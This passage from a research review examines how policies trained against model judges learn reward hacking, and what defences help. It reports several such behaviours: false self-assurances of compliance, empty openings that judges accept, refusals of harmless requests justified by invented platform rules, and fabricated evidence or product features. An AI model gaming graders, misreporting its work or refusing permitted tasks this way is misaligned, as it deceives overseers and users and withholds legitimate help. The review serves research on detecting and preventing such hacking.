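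A developer could easily have missed this decline, because the same policy scored 62.0 on the model-judged Arena-Hard benchmark, 9.1 points above the base policy. Correcting for style reduced the gain to 2.5 points.

These totals don't show whether the 56 answers that claimed compliance were the ones that broke the instructions. But they do help answer an objection that Yang and colleagues raised about sycophancy, that a habit may exist before a grader has any influence. Here the base policy almost never claimed compliance, and only one of the graders made such claims common.

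ReVeR's judge can use tools. When a prompt sets a word limit, a program counts the words, so claiming in the answer to have met the limit doesn't affect the count.

### When the opening is the whole answer

A policy can also earn reward without claiming anything. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with the known one and replied "yes" or "no". In one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

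The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases it wrote "Thought Process:" and stopped. Nearly all the other answers were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct, even though it had the right answers to compare them with.

A policy has little reason to attempt the problem if the judge rewards empty openings. If an empty opening earns the reward 90% of the time, real attempts have to earn it more often than that to be the better strategy.

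The KL penalty in this run was also weak, with β set to 0.01. As a rough guide, if an empty opening earned 0.3 more reward than a real attempt, the formula for ideal training would multiply the odds of the opening by e^30, or about ten trillion. Even so, such a collapse isn't inevitable, and it didn't happen in another run in the paper.

Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges with ten replies that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon. The table gives the false-positive rates for one of these replies, "Thought process:".

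| Judge | General questions | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Competition problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

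Developers have since replaced all these judges with stronger ones, but size did affect how easily they were fooled. Qwen2.5-7B accepted far fewer empty answers than Qwen2.5-72B. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for claims of expert approval, to which larger judges in the same series gave less extra credit. A developer therefore can't choose a judge's size by testing it on only one kind of trick.

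The researchers suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares its own solution with the known answer, ignoring what the policy wrote. Removing the question from the judge's input makes this harder. For Qwen2.5-72B, removing it cut the average false-positive rate across the ten replies from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics, but on a set of open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

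Training also helped. Zhao and colleagues cut off 20,000 solutions after the first sentence, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted almost no empty replies on most of the benchmarks. But the fragments were all openings, and the researchers leave the end of an answer, where a policy might say that it has checked its own work, to future research.

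### Penalizing the boast

Developers have also tried penalizing self-praise directly. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. A model judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was 1 if the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. If an answer missed a single criterion, an assurance that misled the judge about it could therefore raise the reward from 0 to 1. In early experiments, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed".

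One prompt asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy followed each joke with a note in brackets, usually listing requirements that the joke met. It then said that about half of the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, although four of the five did. After that, it revised one joke and reprinted the whole set more than once.

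He and colleagues trained the judge on experts' decisions about whether answers met each criterion, which raised its agreement with human labels from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1 score, where 1 is perfect). They also added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of oddities such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and its last sentence must be complete. Because the reward is all or nothing, an answer that fails either criterion gets no reward.

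They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of example answers. The boasts do disappear in those examples. With the added criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped, but all five involved fruit or vegetables, which is further from the "about half" the user wanted.

Another prompt asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, discussed its punctuation and then rewrote the text several times. A policy trained with the improved judge wrote a single clean invitation, but used nine exclamation points. In both examples, the added checks removed the self-evaluation, but the answers still contained mistakes.

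The benchmark results show some real improvement, though a model judge measured most of it. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the policy met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. On IFEval, which uses programs to check answers, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, but it had little room to rise.

Even if a judge caught every false assurance, the rubric would still have gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge's mistake in applying a criterion from a rubric's omission of something important, such as factual precision or relevance. A false assurance exploits the judge's mistake, but omissions let an answer meet every written criterion and still be worse overall. In the paper's experiments, a trained policy beat its starting model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same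 class compared the answers without it. Stricter checking of the rubric reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

A ban on self-praise can also have side effects. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two safeguards that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used in training its open model Kimi K2. For tasks with complex instructions, a "hack-check layer" looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed them. For open-ended requests, K2 judges pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics. One rule, meant to curb flattery, forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Another targets self-certification by forbidding any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, even if the explanation is true.

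The report warns that these rubrics may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It says the ban on self-assessment also covers disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Other criteria reward a single, clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The company says K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty.

"This answer is complete" and "I might be wrong" both comment on the answer, but only the second gives readers the useful warning that Zhou and colleagues measured. A narrower rule could forbid unsupported praise of an answer and still let the policy express uncertainty.

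## Policies that learn to invent rules and evidence

A grader that sees only the question and the answer can compare a policy's claims about its answer with the answer itself, but it can't check claims about things outside the answer. These include a rule that forbids the request or a statistic that supports a wrong conclusion. Policies have learned to invent rules during training, and there is weaker evidence that training makes invented facts more common or more convincing.

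### A platform policy that didn't exist

The clearest case of an invented rule comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Meta and Yale, wanted to know whether a judge is better for training if it reasons before scoring. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores.

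Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Each judge supplied the reward for training small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

Most of the policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got perfect scores from those judges, but gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b kept rising. These runs looked successful because they didn't show a common sign of reward hacking, where the reward rises while a better judge's score falls.

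A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful, it declined, citing a platform rule against writing such texts. It then marked its answer as finished, added notes praising the refusal, and set out a supposed rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated this rule as real and found nothing manipulative, and it gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

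This is an appeal to a rule, the last of the six kinds of authority claim. The invented rule changes what counts as a right answer, so that a refusal appears correct, whereas a claim of expertise is meant to convince the judge that an answer is right. Like a sentence about credentials, the rule works for any request, because the policy only has to reword it to forbid whatever the user wants.

The trick appeared late in training. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter run could have missed it. Warnings in the judge's instructions didn't prevent it. After seeing manipulative answers in preliminary experiments, the researchers had told the judge to treat any text written to win a high score as very poor. They later tried several new versions of the instructions aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave it high scores.

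### High scores from a different judge

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the chat benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for "hard prompts", which include software engineering and mathematics. A model that does as well as the baseline scores 50%. The table compares the style-corrected scores of two of the trained policies with those of well-known models from 2025.

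| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy in the third row, the one that invented platform policies, was trained without GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 ranked its creative writing above that of much larger models, including GPT-4.1 itself. The policy did far worse on hard prompts. One possible reason is that the judge has to answer each hard prompt itself before comparing the two answers, which makes a missing solution easier to notice. The policies based on Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting model.

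The policy in the second row did almost as well as o3 on both parts. Liu and colleagues had trained it with a judge that picks the better of two answers, and it learned to restate the user's request with invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real wishes, so it could mark the other answer down for not meeting them. The judge wrote its own solution first, but that evidently didn't protect it from this trick. A judge can check whether an answer meets a requirement without noticing that the user never asked for it.

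These experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the false authority, because the invented rules or requirements always appeared with praise for the answer and text that imitated the end of the answer. The imitated ending may matter a great deal. If the judge treats the answer as finished, it may treat the praise that follows as somebody else's assessment or as part of its own instructions. Deleting one element at a time from finished answers and having the same judge score them again could separate the effects.

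### Why the large judge shared the small judge's weakness

All these judges imitated gpt-oss-120b well, but their agreement with it on a fixed set of answers did not predict what a policy would learn from them. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training went on |
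| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell as training went on |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 85.1 | Did not reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The two 4B judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often, but only the judge that had imitated its reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the larger model's reasoning.

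The policy's answers suggest a less encouraging explanation. By imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the small judge may also have picked up its weaknesses, such as accepting a made-up platform policy as real. Tricks that worked on the small judge would then work on gpt-oss-120b too. The other judges had their own weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect the tricks that exploited them. If so, gpt-oss-120b's falling scores in those runs were a useful warning, which the runs with imitated reasoning never gave.

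A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in the runs with the 14B non-reasoning judge. The researchers tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and gpt-oss-120b's scores still fell. Even 0.1, the value used in most of the earlier examples, is a weak penalty when scores run from 0 to 9.

Other researchers also rely on gpt-oss-120b to check their results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies on rewards from small judges, including the related gpt-oss-20b, and then evaluates the finished policies with gpt-oss-120b. Nothing suggests that those policies invented rules. A high score from gpt-oss-120b doesn't rule it out, but reading a few dozen answers probably would.

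### Invented evidence for wrong answers

An earlier experiment tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten programming students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The evaluators saw answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

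In the reading task, a policy based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was trained against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task had no reward model, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule was chosen because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

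The table shows the evaluators' false-positive rates, using only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

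Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the policies were barely more accurate. They spent the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for answers from both before and after training, and slightly longer on the programs written after training, so less effort doesn't explain the increase in approval.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained policy sometimes defended its wrong answers by picking out parts of the passage that seemed to support them. Before training, the policy might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers noticed easily. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, with subtler errors about cause and effect.

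The trained policy also made up evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported its wrong answer with quotations that named researchers and gave economic statistics. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. One evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing with the answer. The policy had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The paper doesn't report how many answers contained invented evidence, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 24-point rise came from this.

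The programs contained no claims, but they still misled people. After training, the policy's incorrect programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, yet only the trained policy's program fooled the evaluator.

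### What a replication found

The reading experiment had a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, not the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics ran the original code, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

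A policy in this position can learn to argue better for a guess but not to choose the right answer, and the reward model can't distinguish real evidence from invented evidence. The paper's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole passage either. The critics reply that those judges had other information that helped them decide whether an argument was correct.

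Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time they gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before it answered. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then kept the new model and prompts but withheld the information again. The reward rose while accuracy stayed close to chance, and accuracy did not decline as it had when they ran the original code.

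These results weaken the claim that ordinary preference training makes models mislead people. Xu had cited the original experiment as an example of how a slightly wrong reward can cause sudden jumps in behavior, but a reward model that can't see the passage has a much larger fault. The 24-point rise is still relevant to graders that can't check evidence, which are common when answers cite sources. The policy earned more reward by arguing more persuasively when the reward model couldn't see the passage, but its accuracy rose along with its reward when both models could see it.

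The replication leaves some questions open. It changed the policy and the prompts as well as the missing text, and it did not repeat the other reading experiment or the tests with people, or retrain the programming policy. The critics did find that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% could still become much better at defending its wrong answers, and accuracy alone would not reveal it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, defining reward hacking as a decline during training in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

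### Invented product features and news

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that policies also invent facts when their audience can't check them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to satisfy users immediately. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. In the main test, a shopping assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers varied what the table showed about it. The table below shows how often an assistant based on Llama 3 8B said the product had the feature.

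| Information available to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test. Before training, about 73% of the assistant's statements that a product had the feature matched its information. Afterwards, only about 39% did, so these statements were much weaker evidence that a product had the feature. The researchers also estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that what it told customers had come to depend less on its table, and that it hadn't become confused about the products.

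After training, unverified claims rose by 55.6% on the shopping test, 9.4% on a broader set of assistant roles and 4.2% on political questions. The effect may have been so much larger on the shopping test because its scenarios and the trained models came from the same earlier project.

Another of the paper's categories, "weasel words", rose by 26.8% in the shopping test. It includes both appeals to unnamed experts ("many experts say") and vague hedges ("may help in some cases"), so the increase doesn't show how often the models appealed to experts. A model judge, o3-mini, assigned the labels. It matched the majority opinion of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

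In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. One version of the training taught the models to imitate the winning messages. A second version also taught them to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

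In one example of the second version, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't name a material. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the news article had reported at least 78. The audience judged the messages themselves, so an invented detail could make a message more attractive without losing it any votes.

The headline result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from a low starting point. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose only slightly, from 0.9% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama. Disinformation in campaign statements rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama.

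The audience's preferences carried over to real people in the one case the researchers tested. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the pitches became more attractive, but not that the invented details were the reason.

### Has a policy learned to claim credentials?

No published study appears to have shown that training against a learned grader taught a policy to claim personal credentials such as a medical degree, though an isolated example could easily go unnoticed in a paper about something else. The nearest setting is probably El and Zou's election task, in which the model writes as the candidate and can mention the candidate's life and career. They measured disinformation and populism but did not count invented qualifications separately.

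The lack of examples is weak evidence that policies wouldn't learn the habit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested what determines which trick a policy learns first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges and looked for 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, such as a lone bracket. For each kind, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the result "exposure". In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy learned a trick, it first learned the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

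A judge's weakness for credentials would have little effect on a policy that almost never mentions any. In the main runs, each training step used 256 answers, and no trick took hold within 300 steps unless it initially earned about two rewards per step. A trick the judge always accepted therefore had to appear in about 0.75% of answers at the start. The unmodified model wrote any of the 14 kinds of answer only 19 times in 174,760, and it learned none of them. Developers usually train assistants to describe themselves as AI, which probably makes first-person credentials rare too.

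This threshold may not apply directly to credentials, because the tricks in the experiment replaced the answer, while a credential can accompany a real attempt and add only a little to its score. A longer run also gives a rare habit more time to spread. In three further runs, a second trick with an exposure of only 0.9 to 1.5 later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often.

Lyu and colleagues made their tricks common enough to study by adding them to a small share of the examples that the policy imitated before reinforcement learning. Researchers could do the same for credentials by adding "as a physician" to 1 or 2% of the example answers on medical questions, training against an ordinary judge, and counting how often the phrase appears afterwards. The questions should be difficult, because none of the policies in the main runs learned a trick on easy problems. This would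 show whether training spreads the habit once it exists, but not how often a policy would pick it up on its own.

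## Hiding who wrote an answer and removing its claims of authority

Along with the question and answer, a model judge often receives metadata such as a filename, a date, the name of a person or model, or a line about the author's profession. Developers can strip out this metadata before grading and leave the answer exactly as the policy wrote it. This is the simplest defense, but it helps only to the extent that authorship labels sway the judge.

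### Swapping the labels on the same answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) measured how labels naming a text's source affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all by human writers. Below each pair, they added a sentence about each text's source, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The judge chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

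The paper measures how much swapping the labels changed the rate at which the judge chose the first text. On the explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the other was labeled "unknown source", but 44% of the time after the swap, a shift of 18 points. The paper describes this as the share of verdicts that flipped, but changes in opposite directions cancel out, so more than 18% of the verdicts may have changed. Averaged over both positions, the answer labeled "expert" won 59% of the time.

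| Labels swapped | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 points | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human and unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human and model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Model and unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Every shift favored the label named first in its row, which gives the ranking expert, human, model, unknown. Most of the shifts are small for a test with 100 pairs, but chance is a less likely explanation because they all go in the same direction. The placing of "expert" above "human" is less certain, because the researchers never compared the two directly. It rests on comparing a shift of 18 points with one of 7.

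*The Judge Who Never Admits* extends this work to six judges and more kinds of label, but reports the expert label only for GPT-4o. On stories, swapping "human" and "model" moved the judges' choices by 7 to 45 points. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge.

The judges' stated reasons did not reliably reveal these effects. In the earlier experiment no reason mentioned a label, and in the later one the judges mentioned human or model authorship in at most 2% of their reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned education more often, in 76% of its reasons on explanatory questions, but in only 13% on stories, where that label changed its choices most. It also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on explanatory questions without consistently favoring either group. To find out whether labels matter, a developer therefore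 has to swap them and compare the verdicts.

### The same text under another filename

Labels still affect current judges, though usually less. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. The texts included an exam answer and an extract from a book, and each appeared under six filenames, such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Chen.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge graded every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 gradings.

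Labeling a document with an AI model's name, rather than a neutral filename or the author's first name, lowered the scores GPT gave by 0.09 points on average and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. The effects on single documents were larger but went in both directions, so they partly cancel in the average. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when it was labeled with Claude's name than with a rival's, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower.

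Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts by language models. All three judges scored them 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. In a small check with the exam answer, the effect also depended on how the judge received the filename. Putting a Claude filename in the prompt, as in the main experiment, raised Claude's score by 0.69 points, but uploading the text as a file with that name lowered it by 0.28.

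In GRPO, training compares each answer with its group's average, so a label that adds the same amount to every score in the group has no effect. The policy wrote all the answers, so they would usually carry the same label. The shifts for single documents suggest that a label could still help some answers in a group more than others. The danger is greater when a judge compares answers by different authors to produce preference data. A reward model trained on that data could learn to prefer the writing style of the authors whose labels the judge favored, and it would keep that preference after the labels were removed.

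### Separating the label from the writing

A judge that prefers text under its own name may be responding to the name or to a writing style that resembles its own. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, put true and false names on 30 blog posts by three models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when the labels attributed them to Gemini. The drop shows that names matter, but the posts kept their original style, which may also have affected the choices. Real product names also carry reputations, so the experiment can't show whether Claude favored itself or rated the name "Claude" highly.

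*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed both complications. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles. Judges scored these selections, which contained no model-written text. The labels identified each selection only as the judge's own or another language model's, without naming a product.

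For each judge, the researchers matched its own selections with others that it had scored about equally without labels. They then showed the judge both kinds, labelled truly or falsely as its own or another model's. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's. The true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten judges both raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other".

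The effect was smaller on 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own story selections after the analysis controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness. This result excludes two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. Removing the labels was enough to prevent self-preference in this case, but a judge has much more to respond to in the policy's own prose than in a list of ready-made sentences.

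### One answer through four steps

A more thorough pipeline would drop the metadata, remove what the answer says about its writer, and rewrite the rest in a neutral style before grading it. In an invented example, a parent asks whether an eight-month-old with a cough can have honey. The policy's answer contains a credential, a true source, an honest expression of doubt, and the dangerous claim that boiling makes honey safe for babies. The claim is wrong because the spores that cause botulism can survive boiling.

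| Step | What the judge would receive |
|---|---|
| No changes | File "dr_lin_model_x.txt": "I have been a pediatrician for twenty years, and honey is unsafe before a baby's first birthday. The CDC warns that it can cause infant botulism. Boiling it first may make it safe. I have checked this answer and it is complete." |
| Drop the metadata | The same answer without the filename |
| Remove statements about the writer | "Honey is unsafe before a baby's first birthday. The CDC warns that it can cause infant botulism. Boiling it first may make it safe." |
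| Rewrite in a neutral style | "Babies under one should not have honey, which can cause infant botulism. Boiling the honey makes it safe." |

Dropping the filename removes two labels but leaves the claim of twenty years' experience. Removing statements about the writer works in this example if the filter can edit within a sentence, because deleting the whole first sentence would also delete the main warning. The rewrite then drops the reference to the CDC, the US public health agency, and changes "may make it safe" to "makes it safe", so the judge would grade a more confident mistake than the one the policy made.

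A different rewriter might use facts about the spores to correct the answer, writing that boiling does not help. The judge could then give full marks to advice that the policy never gave. Training would apply that reward to the policy's original words, including the sentence about boiling, and make the policy more likely to repeat the mistake.

### What a filter can and can't remove

Dropping metadata is the only one of these changes a developer can make completely, because an ordinary program controls what goes into the judge's input. But the policy can put the same authority into its answer, for example by reporting an expert's approval. Dropping metadata also wouldn't have changed any of the answers that Wang and colleagues found to contain assurances about their own quality.

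If a filter removed every such claim before grading, the claims would earn no bonus. According to the formula for ideal training, they would then be as common after training as before. Users would still see them unless the developer also filtered the answers shown to users.

If a filter misses some wordings of a claim, training still rewards the policy for using them. In the earlier example, a claim appears in 1% of answers and a bonus of 0.5 at β = 0.1 raises it to 60%. If the filter catches nine-tenths of the starting claims, the final share is about 14%, and nearly all of those claims use wordings that the filter misses. That is a large improvement, but a test that searches for the original phrases would make the filter look almost perfect. Without a KL penalty, the formula sets no limit on how far the missed wordings can spread.

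Some statements about the writer deserve credit because they give the reader useful information, such as "I could not open the attached file" or "I can't examine your baby." A filter that deletes every sentence beginning with "I" would hide these honest statements from the grader along with false claims about the writer's career.

### What neutral rewriting changes

Language models paraphrase well by an ordinary standard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword 400 answers as thoroughly as it could without changing their meaning. A second model flagged nine as possibly invalid. The researchers read a sample of 40 themselves and found one bad paraphrase, for a prompt that had a single correct answer, such as the name of a country.

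Changes in certainty are much more common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings, then had another model compare how certain each version sounded. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual rater's were. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original, depending on the model that wrote them. Four of the five models made tentative findings sound more certain in 50 to 75% of cases, counting both paraphrases and newspaper-style rewrites.

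Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty lowered the average rate of change in paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in confidence became about equally common, so the bias toward confidence largely disappeared, but many individual findings were still paraphrased incorrectly.

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalized expressions of doubt. With a grader like that, deleting hedges before the grader sees an answer would stop the policy from losing points for them. But the policy would also no longer gain anything from hedging an answer that is likely to be wrong, so its use of words like "may" would depend on what it learned before this training, or would drift.

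There is less evidence that rewriting repairs mistakes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step where a piece of work went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 then found the error in 178 of them, compared with 174 before, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 168, compared with 167. If the rewriter had often corrected the errors, the judges should have found fewer of them. However, the test covered only one step at a time, and a model asked to rewrite a whole answer has more opportunity to improve it.

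Rewriting also hides the policy's own prose from the grader. A muddled answer and a clear one could receive the same score after a good rewrite, so training would do less to make the policy write clearly for its users.

### Style survives rewriting

Even a faithful paraphrase leaves clues to the author. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on paraphrased texts was still right 91.4% of the time, and one trained on one-paragraph summaries was right 58.1% of the time. These classifiers learned from 10,000 examples per model, so a judge without such training may recognize authors less often. But the clues go beyond wording. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, even the choice of story ingredients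 identified the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The supposedly neutral style also suggests a particular kind of author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that classifiers more often predicted that writers were older and had stronger moral concerns after a language model had rewritten their texts. This matters less if the same model rewrites every answer.

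Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising the author makes judges fairer. They looked at cases where a judge compared its own wrong answer about a long passage with another model's right one. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and more likely to choose the right one. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and three other judges gained about three percentage points each.

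Recognition and self-preference went up when each judge paraphrased the competing answer into the judge's own style, although the researchers had expected this fuller disguise to work better. With the difference in style gone, the judges apparently relied on which answer they agreed with, and that was their own. The experiment did not test having a third model rewrite both answers, which might have a different effect. But changing the style can't stop a judge from favoring a mistake it shares with the policy.

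### No test in training

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on scores for stripped or rewritten versions of its answers. The closest work, *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), describes a grader for role play that was trained on pairs of human-written and model-written lines. A language model first restyled the human lines so that the grader couldn't simply learn to recognize human writing. People disagreed with the intended preference in 14.2% of the original pairs, and much less often after the restyling.

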